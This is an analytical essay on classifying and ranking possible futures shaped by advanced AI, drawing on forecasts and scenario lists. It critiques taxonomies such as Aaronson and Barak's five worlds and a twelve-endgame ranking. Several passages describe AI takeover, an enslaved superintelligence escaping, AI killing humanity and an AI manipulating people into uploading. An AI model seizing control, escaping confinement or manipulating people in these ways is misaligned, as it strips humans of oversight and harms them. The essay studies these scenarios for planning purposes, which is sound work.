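The forecasting site Metaculus uses them that way. By July 2025, 230 forecasters had answered its question *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* (2024), which resolves at the start of 2050. They gave 11.8% to *AI-Fizzle*, 27.1% to *Futurama*, 24.7% to *AI-Dystopia*, 20% to *Singularia* and 16.5% to *Paperclipalypse*. Arranging these outcomes as a tree lets one calculate a probability at each fork. The chance that AI doesn't fizzle is about 88%. If it doesn't fizzle, the probability that civilization recognizably continues is (27.1 + 24.7) / 88.3, or about 59%. The probability of a good result is then 52% if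 civilization is still recognizable and 55% if it isn't. Both are close to 50%, perhaps because the forecasters don't know what will happen or because they disagree about what "good" means. We can't tell which from the totals.

The 2050 date in that question is necessary because AI could fizzle in 2030 and revive in 2060, and without a date that future would belong in two classes. Aaronson and Barak borrowed their format from Russell Impagliazzo, who in 1995 described five worlds that would follow from different answers to open problems in complexity theory. His worlds need no date because those answers are mathematical facts, so we have always lived in the same one, even though we don't know which.

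The bigger problem for someone choosing a job is that four of the five classes are defined partly by their outcomes. Daniel Paleka objected in a comment that two worlds that differ only in a single decision by one person could end up in different classes, and that the classification therefore doesn't help anyone decide what to do. I think the post's discussion of regulation supports his objection.

 

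Aaronson and Barak argue that regulation would be superfluous in *Singularia*, and that in *Paperclipalypse* anything short of a worldwide, militarily enforced halt might be futile. For that reason alone, they suggest concentrating on the other worlds. But nobody will know in advance whether such AI systems will be benevolent. When a class of futures is defined by its outcome, success in it is certain or impossible by definition, so no action can look useful. If the biologist merges *Singularia* and *Paperclipalypse* into one class, in which AI outgrows human control and the outcome is still open, her work at the AI company might matter a great deal. Aaronson and Barak do treat the outcome as open on the other branch, where they want antitrust and open-science rules to keep *Futurama* from turning into *AI-Dystopia*.

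### Tegmark's twelve outcomes

The physicist Max Tegmark described 12 outcomes in his book *Life 3.0*. Conn (2017), in *AI Aftermath Scenarios*, summarized them as a plain list for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. Grouping them by who is in control brings out some of the questions that a tree would need:

| Situation | Outcomes |
|---|---|
| AI rules and humans survive | *Benevolent Dictator* (strict rules that most people welcome); *Protector God* (a hidden AI that keeps people happy); *Zookeeper* (some humans live on, miserably) |
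| AI intervenes only to prevent a second superintelligence | *Gatekeeper* |
| AI replaces humans | *Conquerors* (by getting rid of them); *Descendants* (gently, as worthy heirs) |
| Humans confine a superintelligence and use it | *Enslaved God* |
| Humans, cyborgs and uploaded minds live together | *Libertarian Utopia* (with superintelligences, under property rights); *Egalitarian Utopia* (without property, on a guaranteed income) |
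| Humanity never builds superintelligence | *1984* (a surveillance state bans the research); *Reversion* (society gives up modern technology); *Self-destruction* (humanity dies out by other means) |

In the three outcomes of the last row, humanity either gives up the technology for good or goes extinct. The list omits futures in which engineers try to build it and fail, or in which a nuclear war sets the work back by a century, and some of the omitted futures are quite likely.

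The scenarios aren't mutually exclusive either. A *Gatekeeper* that interferes as little as possible could watch over an *Egalitarian Utopia*. An AI that killed most people and kept a few would fit both *Conquerors* and *Zookeeper*. An *Enslaved God* might escape and become a conqueror, so here too the class depends on the date chosen.

This matters little if the purpose is to ask people what they want. Someone who would welcome the *Libertarian Utopia* might hate the *Benevolent Dictator*, though Aaronson and Barak's tree puts both in *Singularia*. It becomes a problem when someone treats the items as classes and assigns probabilities to them.

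Making the list longer doesn't fix this. Globaia's *How It Could Go* maps 26 outcomes by how much control humans retain and how much wellbeing results, and lets users overlay eight routes to AI takeover. Separating routes from outcomes removes one source of overlap. But Globaia also points out that most of its scenarios involve surrendering control, and that majority reflects which scenarios were listed, not how likely they are. Adding 20 more scenarios in which humans stay in charge would reverse it.

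### Five kinds of future without advanced AI

Aaronson and Barak don't divide *AI-Fizzle* any further, but they remark that nuclear power may have disappointed people more for political reasons than technical ones, and they wonder whether AI could fizzle by political fiat. The biologist would need to do quite different work in a world where advanced AI is too expensive than in one where governments forbid it.

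There are at least five kinds of future without advanced AI, and they overlap unless she asks about them in a fixed order. Suppose that 2060 comes and nobody has built it. She could go through these questions and stop at the first yes:

1. Has a catastrophe destroyed people's ability to do the work?
2. Do governments forbid it, when developers would otherwise go ahead?
3. Are developers still making steady progress toward it?
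4. Do they know how to build it, but only at a price that nobody will pay?

If every answer is no, she has reached a technical limit: people have tried and don't know how. The order settles the doubtful cases, so a war followed by a ban counts as a catastrophe if the war has already wrecked the chip factories. (The final class also collects worlds in which people just lost interest. A fussier tree would need a fifth question.)

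*The Future of Humanity* (2009), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, considers what technical limit could permanently prevent a "posthuman condition", meaning a radical change in human life through technology. Superintelligent machines are only one way to reach that condition. Bostrom found no physical law that would rule it out. He argued that difficulty alone wouldn't prevent it either, because a task that can be divided into feasible steps eventually gets done, however many steps there are. Reaching the condition would have to require a technology so complex and so intolerant of error that nobody could build it by trial and error or test its parts separately.

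Bostrom thought it unlikely that such barriers would block AI, biotechnology and nanotechnology all at once. That argument is weaker against a limit on AI alone, which might require only one barrier. But that barrier would also have to prevent uploading, which means scanning a human brain in detail and simulating it on a computer. Bostrom argued that with good enough scanners and enough computing power, engineers might achieve this with only a modest advance in neuroscience. A technical limit that lasts for decades is therefore more plausible than a permanent one.

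Life in this future could still change a great deal. Bostrom extrapolated the economic growth of the previous half century and projected a world seven times richer by 2050 and almost 50 times richer by 2100. Medicine might slow aging. Biotechnology might also let someone design a virus that spreads like influenza and kills like HIV, and nuclear weapons would still exist. The biologist would do well to work on pandemics, and people with other skills could work on the misuse of existing AI, which would remain a problem after AI progress stopped.

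**A cost barrier.** Aaronson and Barak suggest that the data and computing power AI needs may rise so steeply with performance and reliability that people remain the cheaper option for most jobs. Highly valuable AI, like nuclear fusion, might then always be a couple of decades away. (The plateau in Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* combines this with technical failures.)

Separating cost from technical limits is useful because costs can fall. Suppose an AI system able to transform the economy would cost 1,000 times what anyone will pay. If better chips and software halve the cost every two years, ten halvings would close the gap in 20 years. If the cost stays fixed while buyers' wealth doubles about every 20 years, as the world economy has, closing the gap would take about 200 years. So a cost barrier lasts only if the research that would lower costs also stalls.

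A government might pay for one such system, for military use, long before any business would. Most people could then regard AI as a failure while a single state gained a dangerous lead. A small inspection body could be worth having to watch the few projects able to afford the computing power. The biologist could reasonably stay in pandemic work, as long as she tracked prices.

Tegmark's *1984* and *Reversion* scenarios describe a permanent **political prohibition**. Bostrom doubted that humanity could permanently renounce a technology. Enough people would have to turn against a process of innovation that looks unstoppable, and the ban would have to reach every country and every underground group, then hold for tens of thousands of years. If rulers enforced it with mind control or total surveillance, the enforcement itself might transform the human condition.

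These are strong objections to a permanent ban. They say little against one that lasts 30 years, which would cover the biologist's whole career.

The job at the public institution would be the best of her three in this future, since somebody would have to inspect data centers and look for secret projects. The inspectors could also do harm if their powers grew into general surveillance. When the ban ends, developers could go from modest systems to very powerful ones with little warning if chips have improved in the meantime. Before then, researchers could work on alignment, if the ban allowed it, and governments could agree on conditions for lifting it.

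A catastrophe could come before advanced AI. If it drives humanity extinct, only work done beforehand can help. If people survive, a lot depends on what they can rebuild. *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization* (Baum, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) examines recovery step by step. Survivors first need food and water, and enough of them have to live near one another to have children. Estimates of the smallest viable population run from 150 to 40,000. Baum and colleagues think farming would very probably return, because survivors would have seeds, books and the memory that it works.

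They are much less sure that industry would return. It arose only once, in Britain, perhaps because labor there was expensive while energy was cheap. The most accessible fossil fuels and ores are also gone now. But ruined cities would be full of refined metal, and rivers would still provide power. They tentatively treat recovery and permanent loss as about equally likely once industry is gone. Bostrom, though, found it hard to imagine a collapse that humans survived but could never rebuild from.

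A collapse would either end the prospect of advanced AI or only postpone it, depending on which side of the disagreement is right. Baum and colleagues went into more detail, but they sketched their probability curves by hand. Nobody can say from one industrial revolution how likely a second would be.

Pandemic preparedness is an obvious way to make this future less likely. As ways to help possible survivors, Baum and colleagues mention food stockpiles, food production that doesn't need normal farming, refuges, and stores of traditional seed varieties that grow without industrial inputs. But preventing a catastrophe moves probability into the other classes, including ones where advanced AI arrives and kills everyone. How much good the biologist does by preventing a pandemic therefore depends partly on how those futures go.

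**Mere delay.** Bostrom asked people who doubt that some technology will arrive whether they really mean never, even in 200 or 10,000 years. Many probably mean "not soon", which puts their doubts about advanced AI in the delay category.

How much a delay matters depends on what eventually limits growth. Baum and colleagues compare two civilizations that double in size every period, one starting *n* periods after the other. If growth never stops, the late starter is always smaller by a factor of 2ⁿ, so a delay of three periods leaves it at one eighth the size of the other. The same is true if growth stops for both on a fixed date. But if growth stops at a fixed size, because resources run out, the late starter reaches the same size, only *n* periods later.

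In that last case, a delay can lose very little. If civilization then stayed at its full size for a million years, waiting 20 years would lose about 0.002% of the total. Anyone who values all those years equally should accept the delay if it cuts the risk of losing everything by more than about 0.002 percentage points. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today could reject the delay, since some of them will die before better medicine arrives.

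The biologist already knows that a long delay favors the public institution. The institution could also make its early mistakes on weaker AI systems. Pandemics and wars could still happen during the delay.

### The same futures over thousands of years

Bostrom and Baum's group both classify futures for humanity as a whole, with AI as one technology among several. Bostrom has four families of scenarios: extinction, recurrent collapse, plateau and posthumanity. They are close to exhaustive because they come from a single variable, the level of technological development, which can fall to zero, rise and fall repeatedly, level off, or rise until human life is radically different. A species that evolves into something else has technically gone extinct, but to avoid overlap Bostrom discusses that case under posthumanity and reserves "extinction" for dying out without a successor.

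Baum and colleagues sort trajectories into four classes: status quo, catastrophe, technological transformation and astronomical, in which civilization spreads beyond Earth. They think few futures fall outside these classes but acknowledge that some fit more than one, such as a technological breakthrough that causes a catastrophe. The classes follow existing fields of study, from demography to astrobiology. This is a sensible way to divide up research, but anyone assigning probabilities would need a rule for the overlaps.

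A future without advanced AI could belong to any of Bostrom's four families. It could even be posthuman, if biologists slowed aging enough for people to live a thousand years. Classifying all such futures as "plateau" means assuming that nothing else will change either.

In these taxonomies, the answer also depends heavily on the time horizon. Suppose a civilization keeps collapsing and recovering, with a 10% chance in each cycle of going extinct or breaking through to something new. The chance that the pattern is still going is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, after 20 cycles and about 0.5% after 50. The pattern eventually ends unless the chance of escape shrinks quickly from one cycle to the next. Bostrom thinks a plateau could last somewhat longer, for instance under a very stable government with great powers of surveillance. Baum and colleagues don't expect the status quo to last either, and warn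 that people living in it may overrate its durability.

Bostrom makes a more general argument, the Technological Completion Conjecture. He suggests that as long as research and development don't effectively cease, humanity will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. He allows that this could be false, for example if some possible technology stayed out of reach however long people tried. If it's true, high costs and hard problems can only delay advanced AI, and it takes a ban or a catastrophe to prevent it permanently. So over 10,000 years, "no advanced AI" would mostly mean that someone or something had stopped the work, while over the next 20 years it could easily mean that the work was just slow or expensive.

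### Has AI progress stalled?

Aaronson and Barak wrote in April 2023, a month after OpenAI released GPT-4. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), GPT-4 succeeded 50% of the time on software tasks that take a skilled person about 3.5 minutes. In May 2026, METR put the figure for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and said that METR's current tasks can't reliably measure anything longer. The increase from 3.5 minutes to 16 hours is about eight doublings in roughly three years.

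A stall between 2023 and early 2026 is therefore very hard to defend, but a later one can still be defended because a trend that is about to flatten can look exactly like one that will continue. Suppose that in 2023 someone gave a 30% probability to a stall within three years, 30% to a later stall that still came before advanced AI, and 40% to no stall at all. Three years of progress rule out the first possibility, so the probabilities of the other two become 30/70 and 40/70, or 43% and 57%. Her overall probability of a stall should therefore fall from 60% to 43%.

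Of the possible causes of a stall, the measurements count most against a technical limit near the level of today's systems. They are weaker evidence against a cost barrier, because Aaronson and Barak's version of it depends on reliability, and a system that fails half the time may still need a person to check everything it does. They don't help predict whether a war is coming, and fast progress could make a ban more likely by frightening governments.

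*My AI Opinions*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, takes METR's trend as a reason to expect human-level performance fairly early, but treats what happens once AI systems speed up AI research as much less certain. Nobody knows how research progresses when there is far more talent than computing power to run experiments, and the speed-up "could fizzle out completely for lack of compute" or become explosive.

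The slower expert forecasts are compatible with all this. The Forecasting Research Institute's figures from spring 2026 imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), and so about a 60% chance of no AGI by then. The 60% isn't the chance of a stall, because progress could continue for the whole period and still fall short of the institute's demanding definition, which includes a limit on cost. The panel's dates don't show how the 60% divides among delay, cost, technical limits, bans and catastrophes.

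One older forecast combines two of these questions. In October 2024, 89 forecasters gave a median answer of 5% to Metaculus' *Will we reach 2050 without the development of artificial general intelligence*, where a yes also requires the world to have avoided a major conflict by then. The mean was 16%, so a few people gave much higher numbers. If the chance of no AGI by 2050 were 60%, a 5% chance of reaching 2050 with neither AGI nor a major conflict would mean that a world without AGI had only about one chance in twelve of avoiding such a conflict. It seems more likely that those forecasters expected AGI sooner than the institute's panel does, or had a looser definition of it in mind.

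If progress does stop, the biologist will want to know why before she changes jobs. Flat results while companies keep spending more would point to a technical limit, and she could settle into pandemic work for a long time. If investors pulled out first, she should check whether progress has resumed whenever computing gets much cheaper. And if the labs stopped because a treaty required it, the public institution would probably be hiring.

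## Ranking futures from good to bad

After defining classes of scenarios, a planner can rank them from best to worst. Some taxonomies build this judgment into the classes, as Aaronson and Barak do with *Futurama* and *AI-Dystopia*. *Ranking the endgames of AI development*, a post on the forum LessWrong, defines the classes first and then ranks them by the author's personal preference, which makes it easier to see where value judgments are made.

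### Twelve endgames

The author began by listing ways the world might plausibly end up, then worked out what each one assumed and checked whether the assumptions covered every case. This produced 11 yes-or-no questions and 12 "endgames". The numbers fit, because a tree with two branches at every fork always has one more end point than it has forks. "ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence. The questions lead to the endgames if a reader takes them in this order:

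1. Does a disaster set technology back so far that it still hasn't recovered a century from now? If yes, *Major Catastrophe*.
2. Does anyone create ASI, meaning that no human beats it more than half the time at any relevant task done on a computer? If no, *No ASI*.
3. Has someone solved technical alignment, so that developers can give any AI a human preference and be more than 90% sure that it will keep it in unfamiliar situations? If no, skip to question 8.
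4. Does a flipped sign in training make the AI pursue the opposite of what people want? If yes, *Hyper risk*.
5. Does the AI serve only the part of society that created it? If yes, *ASI Aligned to Creators*.
6. Do ten or fewer companies control it? If no, *Decentralised ASI*.
7. Does society also value the welfare of animals and of AI systems that might be sentient? If yes, *ASI Eutopia*. If no, *Semi-Aligned ASI*.
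8. Does AI take over? If no, *Misaligned AI without Takeover*.
9. Does the population fall by more than 99.9% in the following century? If yes, *Everyone dies*.
10. Would more than half of the people rather be alive than dead? If no, *S-Risk*.
11. Would it be better, on average, to live in this world than in 2025? If yes, *AI Takeover with positive externalities*. If no, *AI Tyranny*.

The author ranks them as follows:

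| Rank | Endgame | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ASI Eutopia | A few firms run AI by society's values; people, animals and perhaps AI systems flourish |
| 2 | Decentralised ASI | Many groups, or everyone, control a superintelligence, with some harm from misuse |
| 3 | No ASI | Humanity chooses not to build superintelligence, or can't; history continues with weaker AI |
| 4 | Semi-Aligned ASI | Like rank 1, but only humans benefit, and factory farms may remain |
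| 5 | ASI Aligned to Creators | Life depends on the values of the company or government that built the AI |
| 6 | Misaligned AI without Takeover | AI has the wrong goals but doesn't seize control, perhaps because of strong safeguards |
| 7 | AI Takeover with positive externalities | AI rules, and people live better than today |
| 8 | AI Tyranny | AI rules, and people live worse than today |
| 9 | Major Catastrophe | Nuclear war, climate change or an engineered pandemic, for example, destroys much of civilization |
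| 10 | Everyone dies | AI kills practically everyone |
| 11 | S-Risk | AI keeps people alive in conditions worse than death ("s" is for suffering) |
| 12 | Hyper risk | AI deliberately maximizes human suffering |

The tree combines the branches on either side of the takeover question to keep it small. A fuller tree would also include the takeover question after a yes to question 3, since a careless developer could ignore an alignment method that works.

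The exact definitions sometimes give odd results. If a government ran the only superintelligence on behalf of all its citizens, the answer to question 6 would be no, and this very centralized world would count as "decentralised". *Everyone dies* can leave about eight million people alive, or 0.1% of the present population. If AI kills the rest, human technology presumably won't have recovered a century later, so someone who asks question 1 first could put the same future in rank 9. The author expects some futures to fit the categories badly.

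### What people gain from a ranking

According to Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, many people who expect superintelligence think that outcomes are effectively all-or-nothing and depend on alignment alone. The ranking's author used to agree, but later realized that humanity might never build such AI, for instance because of legal controls, and that two options are too few to describe the future. While working through the tree, the author also found possibilities they hadn't noticed.

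The author compares this to chess, which people play worse if they don't know that a draw is possible. *No ASI* is roughly equivalent to a draw. People who expect alignment to succeed have little reason to seek that outcome, but those who expect it to fail should.

More classes also help people notice when they are talking about different things. Many researchers state a "p(doom)", their probability that advanced AI ends badly. Globaia collected these figures and concluded that people were answering at least four different questions: whether AI will kill everyone, whether it will end or permanently subjugate humanity, whether humans will lose control of it, and whether things will go very badly. Suppose someone gives 12% to *Everyone dies*, 2% to *S-Risk*, 5% to *AI Tyranny* and 10% to a takeover with good results. Her answer is 12% to the first question, 19% to the second and 29% to the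 third, though her beliefs about the future are the same. Her answer to the fourth depends on which futures she considers very bad, and a ranking would show that.

A ranking also gives critics something specific to disagree with. The author ranks *No ASI* third, preferring a world without superintelligence to one in which superintelligence obeys only its makers, even though the makers might use it to cure every disease. This choice is fairly easy to defend if the future described in Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future* is achievable. In that future, people refuse to build uncontrollable AGI and superintelligence but still build many other forms of AI and the institutions to manage them. The choice will seem strange to someone who pictures *No ASI* as a world of stagnant technology.

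Finally, a ranking shows which changes are improvements. If the biologist's public institution could make an AI company answer to society as well as to its owners, that would move the future from rank 5 to rank 4 or higher. She can know this is an improvement without knowing how likely either class of future is.

### End states that may not last

The author assumes that the world settles into a fairly steady state within 100 to 200 years or more, and calls this a rather large assumption, since good and bad regimes have come and gone throughout history. There are two main reasons to make it anyway. Science probably has an upper limit, so change should slow down once superintelligence has made most of the possible discoveries. And a superintelligence that rules would probably have stable values and keep enforcing them. (It might not. The author mentions a partly aligned AI that alternates between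 helpful and destructive policies because it values them about equally.)

Both reasons depend on superintelligence, so they give little support to the third-ranked class, *No ASI*. Under *No ASI*, somebody could still build a superintelligence in 2150 and move the world into any of the other ranks. A person who likes *No ASI* because it leaves time to solve alignment is ranking the futures it might lead to rather than *No ASI* itself.

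Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* supports this way of valuing a future. It proposes that society aim for "viatopia", a good position from which to continue, rather than choose an ideal end state and head for it. One version is a "long reflection", a stable period in which humanity, safe from calamity, debates what a flourishing society would be. On this view, *No ASI* could rank very high if people used the time well, and quite low if they spent it preparing for war.

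A commenter on the ranking objected that *Major Catastrophe* is an event rather than a trajectory, because survivors could recover and reach some of the other endgames, or decline into ranks 10 or 11. The author agreed that it is an outlier and said that an endgame only has to dominate the next few centuries or so.

That reply justifies keeping the category but doesn't settle its rank. Suppose *Everyone dies* is worth 0 and *ASI Eutopia* 100. On that scale, suppose humanity's present prospects, averaged over all the endgames, are worth 60, and living without industry forever is worth 10. Baum and colleagues tentatively gave even odds that industry would return after a collapse. If recovery restores present prospects, those odds make the survivors' long-run future worth 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 10 = 35. That might well be better than AI tyranny, which ranks one place higher. Someone who cares most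 about the billions of people the disaster kills would keep the published order or rank the catastrophe even lower.

### Averages and broad classes

The author describes their own views as largely utilitarian and estimates how good each world is by the quality of life of an average person there. Because this average leaves out people who have died, it produces a ranking the author surely didn't intend. Suppose AI takes over, kills 99% of humanity, and gives the remaining 80 million people long and happy lives. Too many people survive for this to count as *Everyone dies*, and the survivors are glad to be alive and live better on average than people did in 2025. The tree therefore puts this future in rank 7, one place above a takeover that kills nobody but leaves everyone somewhat worse off.

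Averages can also hide large differences between places. If life is very good in one country and very bad in another, the author treats this as several endgames happening at once. That is a reasonable description, but it means the classes are no longer mutually exclusive. A planner would have to decide whether to classify worlds or the lives of people in them before she could assign probabilities.

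The bigger difficulty is that each class gets a single rank but contains both good and bad futures. The author acknowledges that the classes will overlap in value. *ASI Aligned to Creators* overlaps with nearly every other class. Life in it might be about as good as in rank 1 if the creators are generous, or worse than under an indifferent AI tyrant if they are cruel. The tree includes questions that could separate these two cases, such as whether people are better off than in 2025, but only for futures with an AI takeover. *No ASI* likewise includes both a free society and a surveillance state that hunts down secret AI projects.

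Even a single story can be hard to place. In the fan fiction story *Friendship Is Optimal*, a superintelligence named CelestAI persuades people to upload their minds into a simulated world that it controls, where it gives them pleasant lives. One commenter would probably put the story in rank 7 but thought 8, 10 or 11 could also be right. The rank depends on whether an uploaded mind is still the same person, a philosophical question that the tree doesn't include. If it is, that person may be much better off than in 2025, but if it is only a copy, AI has killed everyone who uploaded.

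The author kept ranks 7, 8 and 11 separate because the moral difference between them is so large, but suspects that people in such a world might be unable to tell them apart because there would be so much misinformation. A planner today can't easily direct an action at just one of these ranks, so it may be better for her to merge them and work on preventing takeover.

The author is least sure how to rank *Misaligned AI without Takeover*. A commenter considered it metastable at best, meaning it could last for a while and then change into another kind of future. Its value therefore depends on how long the safeguards hold and whether anyone uses that time to fix the AI's goals.

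### Different values give different orders

*ASI Eutopia* and *Semi-Aligned ASI* differ only in whether society values the welfare of animals and of AIs that may be sentient. Someone who cares only about humans would rate them about equally good and would probably rank both above *No ASI*. Someone who thinks a pig's suffering matters as much as similar suffering in a person might rank *Semi-Aligned ASI* among the worst classes, because a rich civilization could build far more factory farms than exist today.

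The author ranks *Semi-Aligned ASI* below *No ASI* partly because of factory farms. But factory farms already exist, and *No ASI* would not remove them. The ranking could still be right if a superintelligence would preserve society's present values, while people in a world without one could still change theirs. This again means valuing *No ASI* for what might come after it.

The tree also has no question about animals or digital minds under *Decentralised ASI*. If many groups control superintelligences and some run sentient programs for profit or amusement, the number of victims could be enormous. Anyone who takes this seriously might want stronger central control and rank *Decentralised ASI* lower. Someone who is sure that software can't feel anything and also distrusts large companies may well rank it first.

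People who value liberty highly may object most to rank 7. They could see a comfortable life under an unelected AI as a kind of captivity and prefer almost any future in which humans still make the decisions.

Others put preventing suffering before everything else. The published ranking partly reflects this view, since it treats two outcomes as worse than extinction. A strict version of the view would also move *Everyone dies* above *AI Tyranny*, and perhaps above *No ASI*, because no humans would be left to suffer. But where extinction belongs also depends on what the AI does next. *60+ Possible Futures*, which groups scenarios by whether humans build AGI and whether they die, includes one in which an unconscious AI kills humanity and another in which a conscious AI does. The ranking puts both in a single class. If conscious machines would suffer, the second is worse for someone who wants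 to prevent suffering, while someone who would welcome happy successors might think it much better.

Death is another source of disagreement. *Varieties of doom* counts failing to reach an abundant future in which nobody has to die as one kind of doom, and describes the quest to defeat death as the LessWrong community's driving force. By that standard, the third-best endgame on a list published on LessWrong may be a form of doom, unless people can cure aging without superintelligence.

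These people could agree on every fact and on the probability of each class and still want different things to happen, so more forecasting wouldn't make their rankings converge.

### Why an order can't tell people where to work

Suppose someone has to choose between two actions. Action X moves 5 percentage points of probability from *Decentralised ASI* (rank 2) to *ASI Eutopia* (rank 1). Action Y moves 1 point from *Everyone dies* (rank 10) to *No ASI* (rank 3). The gain from each is the probability it moves multiplied by the difference in value:

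| Values of ranks 1, 2, 3 and 10 | Gain from X | Gain from Y |
|---|---|---|
| 100, 95, 80, 0 | 0.05 × 5 = 0.25 | 0.01 × 80 = 0.8 |
| 100, 60, 50, 0 | 0.05 × 40 = 2.0 | 0.01 × 50 = 0.5 |

The ranking is the same in both rows, but Y does more than three times as much good as X in the first, and X does four times as much good as Y in the second. If rank 3 is worth 80, the two actions do equal good when rank 2 is worth 84. The ranking only places rank 2's value between 80 and 100, so we can't determine from it which action is better.

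Counting ranks instead would misleadingly put Y ahead of X, because it treats every step on the list as equally large. X moves 5 points by one rank, which makes 5, and Y moves 1 point by seven ranks, which makes 7. But the step from *ASI Eutopia* to *Decentralised ASI* is clearly smaller than the step from *AI Tyranny* to *Major Catastrophe*, and both are much smaller than the step down to *Hyper risk*.

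Sometimes the ranking alone is enough to choose between two actions. Suppose Y moves 1 percentage point of probability from the 10th-ranked future to one ranked below 2nd, and another action moves the same amount from the 10th to the 2nd. The other action is better under any values that fit the ranking. Real choices are seldom this simple, since people usually have to compare a small chance of avoiding disaster with a larger chance of a modest improvement.

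Whether to ignore *Hyper risk* (rank 12) depends on how much worse it is than *Everyone dies* (rank 10), as well as on its probability. The author considers it extremely unlikely, so most readers would ignore it. But if it is worth −10,000 on the scale above, moving only 0.0025 percentage points of probability from it to *Everyone dies* would gain 0.25, as much as X gains with 5 points in the first row.

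Ranks are also a poor guide to causes. *ASI Eutopia* and *Hyper risk* are the best and worst futures on the list, but they are close together in the tree because both require someone to have solved alignment. Their branches differ only by a flipped sign. Work on alignment could therefore make both more likely, though it would raise the probability of *Hyper risk* very little if developers check their code for this error. Ranks 7 and 10 both follow from a takeover by misaligned AI, and the AI's goals determine which one occurs.

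People also tend to give more probability to an outcome when it is split into several named parts. Takeover by misaligned AI has four classes here, while *No ASI* has one that covers technical limits, high costs, bans and delay. A reader who spreads her probabilities over the twelve classes may therefore give too much to takeover. A class's rank also doesn't determine how much influence a person has over it.

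Another commenter asked what could move humanity from one endgame to another, and the author agreed that working out how to move probability between them was probably a good next step.

### Putting numbers on futures

A common way to turn a ranking into numbers is to ask people about gambles. *ASI Eutopia* scores 100 and *Everyone dies* scores 0. Someone then chooses between *Decentralised ASI* for certain and a gamble that leads either to eutopia or to everyone's death. If she would accept at most a 5% risk of everyone dying, *Decentralised ASI* is worth 95 to her.

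In the example, a person with the first set of values would accept up to a 5% risk of everyone dying to improve on *Decentralised ASI*, and up to 20% to improve on *No ASI*. With the second set, she would accept up to 40% and 50%, respectively. Most people would probably call that reckless, which is a reason to prefer the first set, under which action Y is the best choice.

But some moral views lead to far more extreme gambles. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* argues that most of the value humanity could achieve lies in a narrow range of futures, and that most plausible moral views are "fussy", meaning few futures come close to the best one by their standards. Suppose value grows in proportion to the resources a good civilization uses. With superintelligence, such a civilization might spread across many galaxies, so a world that stayed on one planet would achieve almost none of the possible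 value. If *No ASI* is worth 0.1 on the scale, someone who holds this view should accept a 99.9% risk of everyone dying for a 0.1% chance of eutopia.

Many people will take this as a sign that value doesn't grow in proportion to resources. Someone who thinks it does could reply that *No ASI* needn't mean staying on one planet forever, which would raise its value. *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* also warns that a future with a minute share of the best possible value can sound barren even if people there live well. Our own world might have only a minute share even with all its harm and pain removed. For a planner, the more important effect of a low number is on which risks the scale justifies taking.

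A threshold makes a scale simpler to use. *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome*, a prediction market on the reason for such an outcome, counts a future as "okay" if it meets two conditions. The future must achieve at least 20% of the "cosmopolitan value" (which isn't limited to the good of humans) that a superintelligence could have achieved by correctly doing what humanity would want if humanity were wiser and better informed. The humans alive now must also not die or suffer any other awful fate.

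The second condition matters because the first alone would allow an AI to kill everyone and then build something wonderful. The 20% threshold is harder to justify. If AI systems took nearly all the galaxies and left humanity 0.00002% of the possible value, the result could still be unimaginably good for people alive today, and they would struggle to feel the difference between that share and 20%. On a view that counts value in proportion to resources, 20% is a million times better. The threshold also registers a move from 19% to 21% but ignores one from 21% to 90%, so it is better suited to a market that needs a yes-or-no result than to someone comparing projects.

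A scale can compare futures with reference futures as well as use percentages, as in the seven bands used by some writers on superintelligence. Futures in the top band achieve at least 95% of the attainable value. Those in the second are at least as good as a universe full of human civilizations whose people live much richer lives than ours, and those in the third are at least as good as the same universe with lives like that of a fairly happy person today. The fourth and fifth bands fall short of this but are no worse than an empty universe. Futures in the fourth contain a lot of conscious experience, while those in the fifth contain little or none. Futures in the sixth are worse than an empty universe, and those in the seventh are about as bad as physics allows. The empty universe is a useful benchmark because it separates futures that are merely a waste from those that should never have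 existed, both of which could be called "bad".

A planner who uses bands or numbers can also spread each class over several values instead of giving it one. For example, *No ASI* might be worth 80 because it has a 90% chance of being a free society worth 88 and a 10% chance of being a police state worth 8. Action Z halves the risk of the police state, which raises the average value of the class by 0.05 × (88 − 8) = 4. If *No ASI* has a probability of 25%, the overall gain is 1.0, which is more than the 0.25 from X or the 0.8 from Y with the first set of values. Z leaves the probabilities of all 12 classes unchanged, so a planner who only looked for ways to move the future up the ranking would miss it.

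### Two axes, or two endings

Ranking futures by a single number requires people to decide how much of one good thing they would give up for another. Globaia's map avoids this by plotting human control (left to right) and wellbeing (bottom to top) on separate axes. A comfortable life under AI rule goes in the upper left, and a free but poor society in the lower right.

The map lets readers rank some futures without arguing over values. If one future is at least as good as another on both axes and better on one, people who care about either axis can agree to rank it higher. *AI Tyranny* therefore ranks below both *No ASI* and a takeover with good results, which has equally little human control but much more wellbeing.

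For the other pairs, the ranking depends on how people weigh the two axes. As an invented example, suppose *No ASI* scores 9 out of 10 for control and 6 for wellbeing, while *AI Takeover with positive externalities* scores 1 and 8. If *w* is the weight on control and 1 − *w* the weight on wellbeing, the first totals 6 + 3*w* and the second 8 − 7*w*. The totals are equal when *w* is 0.2, so a person who gives control more than a fifth of the total weight prefers *No ASI*. Two people who accept these scores but rank the futures differently can trace their disagreement to *w*.

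Two axes still leave out animals and digital minds, and the "human control" axis doesn't distinguish a world where ten executives decide everything from one where everybody votes. The public institution that the biologist might join would be most useful for getting from one of those worlds to the other. She would need a third axis to show what it achieves, but each added axis leaves fewer pairs of futures that she can compare without weighting the axes.

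She could also rank endings instead of whole scenarios, as Özcan and colleagues' paired endings allow. A commenter on the ranking wondered where *AI 2027* would fall. It has no single rank because it has two endings. In one, AI wipes out humanity, which is rank 10. In the other, people keep control of AI, which puts it in the top five, at a rank that depends on whom the AI serves. The endings diverge when the leading company must choose whether to race on or slow down, so a reader who has ranked them also knows which decision to try to influence.

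## Weighting scenarios by probability and influence

Even if the biologist knows which ending she wants, she still has to work out how much a given action would help. If each scenario has a probability *p* and an average value *v*, the expected value of the whole future is the sum of *p* × *v*. An action can change the probabilities, the values or both, so for a small action:

change in expected value ≈ sum of (change in *p*) × *v* + sum of *p* × (change in *v*)

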